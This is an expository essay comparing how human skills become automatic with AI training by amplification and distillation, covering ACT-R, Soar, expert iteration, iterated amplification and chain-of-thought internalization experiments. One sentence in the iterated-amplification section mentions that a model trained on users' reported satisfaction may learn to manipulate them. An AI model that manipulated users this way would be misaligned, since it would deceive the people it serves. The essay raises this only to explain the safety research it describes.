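# How human skills become automatic, and what that suggests about distilling reasoning into AI models

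## What practice does to a skill, and what distillation does to a model

People learning to read or type at first work slowly, step by step and with full attention. With practice, they become fast and need almost no effort, a change called *automatization*. Some proposals for training artificial intelligence follow a similar course. Engineers first get better answers from a model by giving it more time to write out its reasoning, tools, or copies of itself that answer sub-questions. This is called *amplification*. They then use *distillation*, which means training a model (the student) to reproduce directly the outputs of a slower or larger system (the teacher). Here the teacher is the amplified model and the student is a new model. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a *round*, and the new model starts the next round.

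Several AI researchers have compared this kind of training to human practice. If the comparison is sound, it is useful, because psychologists have studied for decades what people gain and lose when a skill becomes automatic, and nobody has studied distilled models for that long.

### Three stages of skill

The usual description of how people learn a skill goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1964 divided the process into three stages. Someone learning to drive a manual car, for example, starts in the *cognitive stage* with a list of instructions, which she may mutter to herself: clutch down, lever across, clutch up slowly while the other foot presses the accelerator. The car jerks, and she cannot hold a conversation. In the *associative stage* she corrects her errors one by one, the muttering stops, and parts of the sequence no longer need her attention. In the *autonomous stage*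 she can change gear while holding a conversation, and might have to think before she could say which foot moves first.

The most visible change with practice is in attention. Wulf, in *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals*, describes learners who at first control their movements largely consciously, later control only some parts that way, and eventually hardly any. Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, wrote that reaching reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes a hundred hours or more, and that improvement in the autonomous stage often continues indefinitely.

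The three stages describe learning only roughly and explain little by themselves. *C-SMB 2.0*, a review of more than 25 years of research on short sequences of key presses, treats the classic model as a loose interpretation of everyday observations and data on aimed movements. The review adds an earlier phase of about 10 to 20 trials, in which people only react to each signal as it appears.

Anderson explained Fitts's stages by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. *Declarative knowledge*, which the learner driver has, consists of facts that a person can state but that other mental processes must interpret before she can act on them. *Procedural knowledge*, which the experienced driver has, is a readiness to act in a given situation without first recalling a fact. As the psychologist Eliot Smith observes, a person can often learn a fact from hearing it once, while a skill usually takes repeated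 and laborious practice. The distinction also explains the muttering, because a learner who works from facts has to keep them in working memory, the small store of what she has in mind at the moment, and rehearsing them aloud keeps them there. In Anderson's theory, named ACT, learners move through Fitts's stages as they convert declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge.

### Expert iteration

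The AI half of the comparison took shape in 2017, in work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presented a method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The method's *apprentice* is a neural network that takes in a position and immediately proposes a move. Its *expert* is a tree search, a program that simulates many possible continuations (10,000 per move in most of the experiments) and chooses the move it has explored most.

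In each iteration, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert searches from each position and records its choice, and the researchers train a new apprentice to predict those choices. They then put the new apprentice inside the search, where its proposals steer the simulations towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too. DeepMind independently developed the same method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

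According to Anthony and colleagues, the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much the next apprentice can gain, and how closely the next apprentice approaches its expert determines how much of that gain it gets.

The human parallel comes from the paper's own opening lines. Dual-process theory divides human thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, rule-based System 2. A person studying a board game uses both. She chooses which lines to analyse by intuition, and repeated analysis slowly improves that intuition. On this reading, training the apprentice corresponds to a player sharpening her intuition on example problems, and the stronger search corresponds to her analysing with that better intuition.

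### Iterated amplification

A game of Hex has a winner, so the search always has a measure of success. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a method for tasks that lack any such measure, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. No person can do such a task well enough to demonstrate it, and the consequences take years to show. Training a model on an easy substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, can lead it to manipulate the users.

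Their solution assumes that a person who cannot answer a large question can still divide it into smaller ones and combine the answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with the defence of a large computer network. Nobody can manage every detail of the job, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the interaction of the two. She can keep splitting until the questions are small enough to answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

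A person H receives a question Q, asks a model X a fixed number of sub-questions one at a time, and then composes an answer A. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify$^H$(X) for this combination of H and several copies of X. X then trains on the pair (Q, A), without the exchanges in between. At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone, and X learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. Once X has learned these, it can help H answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. To reduce H's work, a second model learns to imitate how H divides questions and combines answers, and this imitator produces the training data for X.

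Christiano had described the similarity to AlphaGo Zero a year earlier, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In both systems, a fast model learns to bypass a slow process that itself uses the model, so every improvement in the model also improves the process it learns from. A reader raised a limit to the comparison in the discussion below the post. A simulated game of Go ends with a winner even when both sides play badly, which gives the search some outside correction that a person combining sub-answers doesn't get. Christiano and colleagues treat this lack of an external objective as the main difference between their method and expert iteration.

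Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The program had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. So the loop can run stably without anyone providing answers to the hard questions. They acknowledge that their experiments did not test whether people can divide real questions in this way.

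### What the student learns to match

The distillation step has a simple mathematical form. Let $T(\cdot \mid Q)$ stand for the probabilities that the amplified system gives to the possible answers to Q, and $S_\theta(\cdot \mid Q)$ for those of the student, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}\left[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid Q)\,\|\,S_\theta(\cdot \mid Q)\big)\right].$$

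KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same. $\mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}$ denotes an average over questions from some distribution D. The goal is to make the student's answers differ as little as possible, on average, from those of the amplified system. If the teacher puts all its probability on a single answer A, the divergence reduces to $-\log S_\theta(A \mid Q)$, a penalty that grows as the student gives A less probability.

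Anthony and colleagues compared this single-answer version with one that trained the apprentice to match the share of search simulations given to each move. The two apprentices predicted the expert's chosen move about equally often, but the second played better. When a teacher's search is split between two good moves, that split seems to be worth teaching to the student.

The formula does not include the sub-questions, so a student that reaches the right answer by its own route scores as well as one that retraces the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect this. They regard the decomposition as scaffolding for training and think the student may learn shortcuts that handle a problem as a whole. The version of the scheme that trains by matching answers later became known as imitative amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as repeatedly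 training a model M to imitate the amplified M.

In an example adapted from the 2018 experiments, a table assigns to each of 64 numbers another number from the same 64, with no number assigned twice. The task is to find the number reached by starting at x and following the table k times. The first model can look up only a single step. In round one, the amplified system answers a two-step question by calling the model for one step from x and then one step from the result, and the student learns to give the two-step answer directly. In round two, the system splits a four-step question into two two-step questions, each of which the new model answers directly. If no round loses anything, then after n rounds one direct answer replaces a tree whose $2^n$ leaves are single-step lookups. Five rounds give 32 steps and twenty give 1,048,576, although each round calls the current model at most twice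 per question.

The number $2^n$ measures the work behind an answer, which may be far more than the work the student does. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each direct answer, so it cannot carry out a million steps one by one. It has to learn a shorter method, and if none fits in the network, a round cannot be lossless, however many examples the engineers supply. Even in these small experiments, where training ran continuously instead of in separate rounds, the student was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated.

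### Computation paid for once

Others besides Anthony and colleagues have drawn a comparison with System 1 and System 2. In *ThinkSum*, a paper on reasoning with language models, Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that repeated use compresses the functions of System 2 into the intuitions of System 1, and they liken this to the way larger models do in one pass what smaller ones cannot. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) pairs learned networks with System 1 and planning with System 2, but warns that nobody knows how similar the artificial and human processes are. These works use the parallel as motivation or as a teaching aid, and none of them tests it. The parallel is also incomplete, because dual-process theory distinguishes slow thinking from fast but leaves the question of how the slow kind becomes the fast kind to research on skill. The papers on expert iteration and iterated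 amplification do not cite that research.

*Amortized inference*, a term from statistics and cognitive science, describes both cases more exactly. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) explains it as doing computation in advance in order to answer a wide range of later queries quickly. If a slow answer takes s units of computation, a fast one f and the preparation t, the preparation reduces total computation once the number of questions exceeds t/(s − f).

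Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that human reasoning works in this way. They give the example of a well-known blotchy photograph that conceals a dalmatian, which most people struggle to see the first time but recognize immediately afterward. In their first experiment, 146 people read about a military hierarchy whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. The participants judged from reports on some officers whether another had defected. One of the harder questions contained an easier one, and half of the participants saw the easier one first. Gershman and Goodman worked out what each person's easy answer implied for the hard one. The implied and actual answers correlated among people who had seen the easy question first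 (r = 0.28) but not among the others (r = −0.11). In a second experiment, seeing the easy question first also made people faster on the hard one. The correlation is weak and the evidence modest, but the answers and response times both support the argument.

These participants reused a particular result, whereas distillation fits one function to a whole distribution of questions. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2019) propose a human counterpart to distillation. In their theory, people acquire a fast recognition model that adapts to the questions they usually meet, and this adaptation explains some systematic mistakes. By changing the mix of questions, they could make participants give too little weight to either new data or prior knowledge.

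Amortization reduces the computation needed to produce an answer, but the term doesn't specify whether the learner has stored past answers or a general rule. It also doesn't specify how good the resulting answers are, and comparing practice with distillation raises three questions about their quality.

Experiments by Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of people's fast answers depends on which questions they have been practising. Similarly, a student model that matches its teacher on average may still be badly wrong on questions that seldom came up in training.

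A practised skill carries over to some new cases. Someone who has learned to drive one manual car will manage another, though a motorcycle is less certain. Iterated amplification needs broader training coverage than it first appears, because Christiano and colleagues require the training distribution to include every sub-question that arises along the way as well as the questions people care about.

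The scheme depends on later learning being able to build on earlier learning, because the student in one round is the assistant in the next. A model that gives four-step answers helps only if those answers can serve as parts of eight-step ones. Gershman and Goodman's participants used an earlier answer as part of a larger one, within a series of six questions about one small hierarchy. Gershman and Goodman left open the problem of when stored results can combine more freely than that.

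## How stated rules become direct action in ACT-R

The idea of amortization doesn't specify what a practised person has stored. Anderson proposed that she has stored rules. He built his theory, ACT (later versions are called ACT-R), as a computer program, so he had to describe every step from a stated fact to an automatic action in enough detail for the program to run.

### Facts and the rules that interpret them

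A *production rule* pairs a condition with a mental or physical action, and each application of a rule counts as one step of thought. One arithmetic rule applies when the goal is to add a digit to a running total and memory supplies the sum of the two. It then makes that sum the new total. Anderson needed twelve such rules to simulate column addition. For a column containing 4, 8 and 3, the simulation sets the goal of working down the column, reaches 12 and then 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1.

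The program compares the conditions of its rules with the contents of working memory, which include the current goal. If several rules match, the most specific takes precedence, so a rule for the plural of *man* overrides the general rule that adds an *s*. If neither of two rules is more specific, the stronger one tends to apply. Rules gain strength through successful use.

A beginner starts a new task with facts from a teacher or textbook and general rules from earlier learning, such as rules for working through a list or copying the pattern of a worked example, but no rules specific to the task. She uses the general rules to retrieve each fact, work out what it requires in the present case and act on it. Anderson calls this *interpretation*, a term from computing for carrying out a program line by line without translating it first. Interpretation is flexible but slow, because the general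 rules take small steps and retrieving each fact takes time. It also fills working memory. Anderson watched geometry students repeatedly redo the same work because they had forgotten a result they needed.

### Composition and proceduralization

*Knowledge compilation* converts interpreted facts into rules for a particular task. Anderson illustrates it with dialling a telephone number. The caller starts with two general rules: one dials the first digit of a number, and the other dials whichever digit follows the last one dialled. *Composition* merges rules that have applied in sequence, so these two become a single rule that dials the first digit and then the second. The caller still has to keep the number in mind until *proceduralization* builds it into the rule. For Mary's number, 432-2815, the merged rule becomes one that dials 4 and then 3 when the goal is to dial Mary's number. As both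 processes continue, the caller ends up with one rule that dials all seven digits. Anderson writes that he knows some telephone numbers as procedures for dialling them rather than as facts.

In general, composition turns the rules "if A then B" and "if C then D" into

$$\text{IF } A \text{ and } (C - B) \text{ THEN } B \text{ and } D,$$

where C − B stands for those conditions in C that the action B has not already brought about. If every neighbouring pair merges on each pass, the number of steps halves each time, and 32 steps shrink to one in five passes, the same arithmetic as in the table-lookup example. Anderson also allows for slower progress, in which N steps become $Na^n$ after n passes, with a above one half when some pairs fail to merge.

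Working memory limits how large merged rules can grow, because each carries the conditions of both its parts and can apply only while working memory holds a match for every condition. Proceduralization also eases this limit. In Anderson's simulation of a geometry problem, it cut one merged rule's conditions from six to two, because the other four had served only to retrieve the relevant postulate.

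Merging also has to be selective. If a child hears the teacher's footsteps between two steps of a sum, a process that merged all consecutive rules would make the sound of footsteps a condition for adding. Anderson therefore restricts composition to cases where one rule sets a goal and the other meets it.

ACT-R needs a record of the steps because it builds the compiled rule from them. The student in iterated amplification gets no such record, so it has to find its own way to the answer.

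### A geometry student and some programmers

Anderson's best-known evidence comes from a student learning the side-angle-side postulate, which says that two triangles are congruent (the same in shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them in one match those in the other. On the first problem that needed the postulate, the student paused about ten times, reread its wording more than once, and searched the diagram for one side, then the other, then the angle. He also lost track of what he had already worked out. After four more problems, two of which used the postulate, he glanced at a new diagram and immediately named the postulate as a guess.

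Anderson took three changes as signs of compilation: the student worked faster, no longer recited the postulate, and no longer matched it piece by piece. These changes fit the theory, but they come from one student thinking aloud, and someone who had only noticed that the exercise resembled an earlier one might have sounded much the same.

Beginners in the programming language LISP provide firmer numbers. Their first exercise was to define a function that returns the first item of a list, and their next was to do the same for the second item. Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, describes a simulation that solved the first exercise by copying a textbook example, as one learner had done, and reproduced her main steps. From that solution it compiled two new rules, one for the layout of a function definition and one for filling in the function's argument. Students who worked with a computer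 tutor improved sharply on the same two parts of the task:

| Part of the task | Median errors, first exercise | Median errors, second exercise | Median time, first exercise | Median time, second exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the definition | 2 | 0 | 237 s | 96 s |
| Argument of the function | 3 | 0 | 96 s | 26 s |

Compilation predicts such large gains after one problem, and the gains occur where the simulation formed its new rules. However, they could also have come from students remembering their first answer and adapting it.

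The results also fit poorly with Anderson's earlier conclusion that people merge steps readily but build particular facts into a rule only after ample evidence that the same case will recur. He had inferred this because people settle into a fixed sequence of steps after about six similar problems (the Einstellung effect), while automatization in laboratory search tasks takes hundreds of trials. In the simulation, however, rules specific to LISP appeared after a single exercise.

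### Why learning starts with facts

Compiled rules are much faster, and Anderson once proposed that people can form them directly from instruction. He gave up the idea after critics objected that such a mechanism was too powerful to be human.

He argues that skills start as declarative knowledge partly because a learner cannot tell in advance which rule she will need. A textbook defines congruent segments, but she finds out that the definition can justify a line of a proof only when she is stuck on that line. A rule also has to fit with all the goals and rules she already has, and neither she nor her teacher knows how these are organized.

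Anderson's other reason is safety. A person can hold a fact without letting it control her behaviour, and a false belief is much easier to correct than a faulty procedure. Anderson imagines telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. If the child stored this as a production rule, it would mark every goal as achieved as soon as he adopted the goal, and he would never try to do anything again. It does little harm as a fact, because although the child may believe it for a while, he soon notices that it contradicts other things he knows and labels it a lie.

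One of the geometry students had a milder experience of this kind when he tried to adapt a proof about equal lengths to a problem about unequal ones by swapping the symbols. He ended up with BC > BC, saw at once that this was absurd, and dropped the analogy.

The same concern explains why compilation should be gradual. Suppose a procedure includes pulling a lever. While its steps are separate, other rules can check whether pulling the lever would do damage in the present situation. Once the steps have merged, that check may disappear. During slow compilation, the person still partly monitors her actions for a while and can catch such a mistake. Anderson adds that, according to folk wisdom, people learning to fly make most of their errors at the intermediate stage, when unmonitored mistakes could slip in. This is thin support, and the whole argument shows only that starting with declarative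 knowledge would be a sensible design, not that people do so.

As a point about design, though, it also applies to distillation. An engineer can read, doubt and delete a conclusion that is only text in a model's prompt. Once training has built the conclusion into the model's parameters, removing it takes further training, and it may be hard to tell whether the removal worked. But engineers, unlike Anderson's learner, can keep a copy of the model from before the training round and go back to it.

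### Production compilation

Anderson later abandoned knowledge compilation in its original form. According to Taatgen and Lee's *Production Compilation* (2003), he did so because he had too little evidence for it and because the program had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which sent it into endless loops or made it stop too early. Taatgen and Anderson replaced it with *production compilation*, which composes and proceduralizes in a single operation and allows each rule at most one retrieval from declarative memory.

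Adding three numbers shows the effect of this limit. A person might use one rule to request the sum of the first two numbers from memory, another to request the sum of that result and the third number, and a final rule to give the answer. The older mechanisms could merge these into one rule that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do even after long practice. Production compilation merges two rules by deleting the retrieval between them and writing the retrieved fact into the new rule. Someone who often adds 1, 2 and 3 therefore ends up with a rule that gives 6 for those numbers. The rule doesn't apply to 9, 3 and 4, so she still has to add those step by step.

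Each new rule is narrower than the rules it came from, and people acquire such rules only for situations that come up often. On this account, a practised skill consists of many specific shortcuts, and people still use the general rules for everything else.

Taatgen and Lee tested the mechanism on a simulated air traffic control task. Planes join a queue about every seven seconds, and the player moves them through three holding levels and lands them. The wind, the state of the ground and the type of plane determine which runways are allowed. The model started with instructions for the task, stored as facts, and with general rules for looking at parts of the screen, pressing keys and switching goals. Taatgen and Lee left all of ACT-R's settings at their defaults and compared the model with 65 undergraduates over ten trials of ten minutes each.

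The number of planes the model landed per trial followed the students' learning curve closely (r² = 0.97). The fit was also close for the time taken to land one plane (0.98), and somewhat looser for fetching a plane from the queue (0.91) and for the individual keystrokes of a landing (0.87). Because r² measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, it can be high even when there is a constant gap between them. The model was slower than the students at fetching planes, and much slower at moving them between levels.

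The model also outperformed the students on the first few trials, because it started with a sensible strategy and the location of everything on the screen, both of which the students had to discover. The experiment therefore supports an account of how people get faster at following instructions they already have, but it provides little evidence about how they work out what to do.

Taatgen and Lee also show that a compiled rule can be wrong. A player who has landed a DC-10 on the short runway may recall this the next time a DC-10 appears and land it there too. Compilation then produces the rule that DC-10s land on the short runway, although this is allowed only in some weather. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of relying on past experience, not to compilation. That seems fair, but it also means that compilation speeds up bad methods as readily as good ones.

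### Chunking in Soar and the utility problem

Soar, a program intended as a basis for general intelligence, learns in a related way. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how it solves a problem by choosing one step after another. When its rules do not settle a choice, for example because two moves look equally good, Soar reaches an *impasse*. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and can use all of its problem-solving methods to do so. When it succeeds, it stores a new rule that leads directly from the relevant features of the situation to the result. The next time a similar situation arises, Soar applies the rule and avoids the impasse.

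Laird and colleagues call this *chunking*. They took the word from memory research, where a chunk is a group of elements that a person recognizes and handles as one unit. In Soar, though, a chunk is a production rule. Newell and Rosenbloom had first used the idea to explain the power law of practice, the regular way people speed up with repetition.

Soar keeps all its long-term knowledge in rules and has one learning mechanism, whereas Laird and colleagues count six in the version of ACT from that time. Soar's learning loop resembles expert iteration, but Soar searches only when its rules don't determine what to do next. It then builds a new rule from the steps that resolved the impasse, instead of training on many examples.

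Every stored rule has a cost, however, because the program has to keep checking whether it applies. Researchers met this problem in PRODIGY, a system that learned rules for guiding its own searches by working out why a choice had succeeded or failed. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the condition for such a rule to be worth having: over time, the benefits of applying it must exceed the costs of testing whether it applies. If testing costs m at each decision, and the rule applies at a fraction p of decisions and saves s each time, the rule pays only when

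$$p\,s > m.$$

A rule that saves 100 steps of search but applies at one decision in 50 saves an average of two steps per decision, so testing it must take less than two steps. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, warned that rules learned through explanation-based learning may not be useful in practice, and PRODIGY accordingly estimated how much computation its learned rules required and how much they saved. The risk that learning makes a program slower became known as the *utility problem*. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* identifies two causes: some individual rules take a long time to match, and many rules that are each quick to match can together slow the program.

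People do not seem to slow down in this way as they become more expert. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, explains this by a process that runs in parallel in the background and makes each piece of knowledge available according to the odds that the person will need it. These odds depend on how useful the knowledge has been before and on the present context:

$$\log(\text{odds of need now}) = \log(\text{odds from past use}) + \log(\text{evidence from context}).$$

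Context can matter a great deal. In a count of *New York Times* headlines that Anderson cites, "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on a given day, but a 75% chance if "virus" appeared too. In an experiment, people completing word fragments combined past use and context as the formula predicts.

A trained network avoids the utility problem in a different way. It uses a fixed amount of computation for each direct answer, so extra knowledge does not slow it down. In this respect it differs from a store of rules, and the difference favours distillation. The drawback is that everything the network learns has to share a fixed number of parameters.

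### Faster, or better informed?

Compilation and chunking make a reasoner faster, but it is less clear that they add to what it knows. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, made this question precise using Newell's idea of the *knowledge level*, which describes a system only by its goals and what it knows, ignoring how it computes. At this level, a system knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so anyone who has learned the rules of chess already knows how to play perfectly.

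Dietterich compares what a system knows at an earlier and a later time. If it can answer every question it could answer before and at least one more, it has learned at the knowledge level. If it performs better but its knowledge stays the same, he calls the change *symbol-level learning*. His example is LEX, a program that practised solving calculus integrals. LEX had the standard operations from the start and could solve any solvable problem with enough time and memory. Practice only made it faster, by teaching it which operations to try first.

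The program AQ11, by contrast, used 290 examples of diseased plants to produce rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. The rules do not follow logically from the examples, so AQ11 gained knowledge in Dietterich's sense, but it also could have been wrong.

Compilation in ACT is almost entirely symbol-level learning. Anderson notes that compiled rules do not change what the system does, except when they alter which of several matching rules takes precedence. Chunking in Soar need not have this limit. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) got Soar to memorize new material and to generalize from several examples, which counts as knowledge-level learning.

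Under Dietterich's definition, a chess grandmaster who has studied for years has learned nothing at the knowledge level, because the rules of the game already implied everything she found out. He called this very unsatisfying and proposed treating the grandmaster as two systems. One has the rules and could in principle search through every possible game. The other stores patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and it gains knowledge as she studies even though the grandmaster as a whole does not.

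Dividing her in two preserves the definition but does not fully answer the complaint behind it. No real player has time to work out what the rules imply. When a player has to move within a few minutes, a faster method changes which problems she can solve, and that looks like a gain in competence by any ordinary standard.

The air traffic simulations support this view. In the first trials, Taatgen and Lee's model fetched a plane, landed it and then fetched the next. After practice, it kept a stock of planes ready and landed them whenever a runway was free, as skilled players do. The pattern changed because the model could now fetch planes faster than it could land them, not because anyone had given it a new strategy.

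Lee and Taatgen found something similar in *Multitasking as Skill Acquisition*, using a version of the model that could check the wind while the cursor was moving. At first it was too busy retrieving instructions to do this. As compilation removed the retrievals, it had time for both. This version matched the students' delay in responding to wind changes much better than one that checked the wind at a fixed point in the landing procedure.

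So speed does add competence when time is short, but how much depends on the problem. If each further move in a game multiplies the positions to examine by 30, a program made a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead. Compilation helps more when it replaces a long sequence with a short one that later sequences can build on, as in the table-lookup example.

Getting faster also does not give a system a premise it lacks. If LEX had lacked the rule for integration by parts, and no other rule could replace it, practice would not have let it solve the problems that require that rule.

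Dietterich's division of the grandmaster fits iterated amplification well. The amplified system could already produce the answers, so the system as a whole learns nothing new from a round, but the student does. The student learns these answers by fitting a function to examples, so it is more like AQ11 than ACT. A compiled rule can be trusted about as far as the steps that went into it. Even if every answer the student learned from was correct, that doesn't justify the same trust in its answers to questions outside its training data.

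## Training a network to answer without written steps

Composition in ACT-R merges two steps of thought into one rule, and language models can go through a similar process. A model first reaches answers by writing out its intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. Engineers then train it to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning. This training, called *internalization*, is the simplest case of amplification followed by distillation, because the slow system is the same model writing out its reasoning.

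### Why written steps add computation

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers once, which is called a *forward pass*. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, in which each layer processes every position in the text at once and can use information from any earlier position. But each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A network with 12 layers can therefore perform only about a dozen operations in one pass if each operation depends on the result of the one before.

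Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. Each result the model writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass takes it through all the layers again. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that generating m tokens takes m forward passes in sequence. A network with L layers can therefore run a calculation through about mL layers instead of L. With 12 layers and 100 tokens of working, that is about 1,200 layers.

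Learning to answer without written steps does not raise the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a model trained on written chains of reasoning has the same limit as one trained without them, because both answer in one pass. Training changes only what the network does within that pass. The network must either fit the old steps into its layers or use a shorter method.

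A forward pass allows few steps in sequence but many calculations at once, so it can often use a shorter method than the written one. Someone who adds 32 numbers one by one needs 31 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If 16 people each add one pair, then eight of them add pairs of the results, and so on, they reach the total in five rounds. A transformer can divide work across positions in the same way. Whether it can internalize a task depends on whether the steps can be regrouped like this and whether the model learns the regrouping during training.

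### Dropping all the steps at once

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) based their approach on how human skills become automatic. They give the example of a driver whose new route to work becomes "compiled" into the subconscious, and they aimed to compile a language model's reasoning in the same way.

Yu and colleagues worked with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. The model first answered a set of questions using a slower method. The researchers then discarded the intermediate text and kept only the final answers that passed a consistency check. On some tasks, the model answered each question several times and they kept the majority answer. On tasks where the model judged which of two responses was better, they swapped their order and dropped the question if the verdict changed. Nobody supplied correct answers. They then trained the same model further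 to give the surviving answers directly.

| Slower method | Task | Direct answers | With the slower method | Direct answers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Rewrite the question without biased hints, then answer | Trivia questions with misleading hints | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
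| Score two responses on several criteria, then average | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Three of the four methods distilled well, and the model used far fewer tokens afterward. When judging responses, it went from about 2,100 tokens per verdict to four.

In several rows the student beats its teacher. This can happen because the consistency check removes many of the teacher's mistakes before the student sees them. On the last-letter task, accuracy reached only 87.5% without the check. Much of the gain on that task did not come from slow reasoning, since training the model on its own filtered *direct* answers already raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. The same control did not improve accuracy on the coin flips (54.5%), so they are better evidence that the model learned something from the slower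 method.

Distilling chain of thought failed on school mathematics, where the student scored only 7%. Just 57% of the answers in the training set were correct, but a student that had learned to reproduce even those would have scored far higher. Yu and colleagues say that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning from their other tasks, and they leave open the question of when distillation works.

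The depth limit is a plausible explanation. Rephrasing a question or deleting a hint before answering doesn't add a long calculation. Scores on separate criteria don't depend on one another, so a network can work them out at the same time. Even the coin problem doesn't need step-by-step tracking, because only the number of flips matters, not their order. In a word problem, by contrast, the second step usually needs the result of the first.

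### Removing the steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had more success with arithmetic by taking the steps away a few at a time. They began with a model that had learned to write out all its working. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples, trained the model until it coped, deleted a few more, and continued until only the answer remained. If x is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the tokens of the working and y the answer, then after the removal of s tokens training minimizes

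$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

The model writes out all its working at s = 0 and answers directly at s = m. Yu and colleagues had in effect skipped to s = m. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, and training removes it one digit at a time until the model goes straight from the question to 408.

Their test model was GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that was already five years old. The table shows how often the model got a product exactly right. The table also includes an earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), that trains a network to predict what happens inside the layers of a teacher model that writes out its steps.

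| Training | 4-digit numbers | 5-digit | 7-digit | 9-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicting the teacher's internal activity | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradual removal of steps | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most important comparison is between the first and third rows, which use the same network and the same final task. It shows that GPT-2 Small had the capacity to do nine-digit multiplication without written working, but training on answers alone did not teach it to do so. The final model is also 11 times faster than the one that writes its working, which takes 246 tokens for nine-digit numbers. It still makes a separate pass through the network for each of the product's 17 or 18 digits, which it writes starting from the last.

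The gains were smaller on school mathematics. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, solved 38% of the problems when trained on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, another open model, improved only from 28% with answers alone to 31% after gradual removal, compared with 74% with written steps.

The procedure is also fragile. During training on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero before it recovered, and it did not recover when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens at a time instead of 8. In two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seed, one model mastered the task and the other failed. Deleting the written steps from the end instead of the beginning also gave poor results. They suspect this is because late steps depend on early ones and leave the network few positions in which to do the computation. Anderson wanted compilation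 to be gradual so that people could catch their mistakes, whereas this training fails unless the steps are removed gradually.

### What replaces the steps

A network trained to stop writing out its steps might still perform the same steps internally, one layer after another, or it might use a different method. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

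They first define what full internalization would be. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the answer that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives directly to the input x, and $P(h_\theta)(x)$ the answer it reaches when some procedure P, such as writing T steps, uses it repeatedly. New parameters $\theta'$ internalize the procedure if the new network is faster and

$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

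This is a stricter standard than the one in distillation, which asks only for a close match on average over the training questions.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to simulate *semiautomata*, devices that hold a state and change it by a fixed rule whenever an input arrives. Most were counters, which work like a clock with n hours. Each input moves the hand forward by some number of hours, and the network must output the hand's position after 15, 20 or 25 moves. They trained the networks in three ways, with 30 runs per setting, and counted the runs that exceeded 95% accuracy.

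Networks trained only on the final position failed to learn the task, while those trained to write down every position along the way learned it easily. Networks trained with written positions that were then removed one by one, as in the method of Deng and colleagues, also often succeeded, some with only a single layer.

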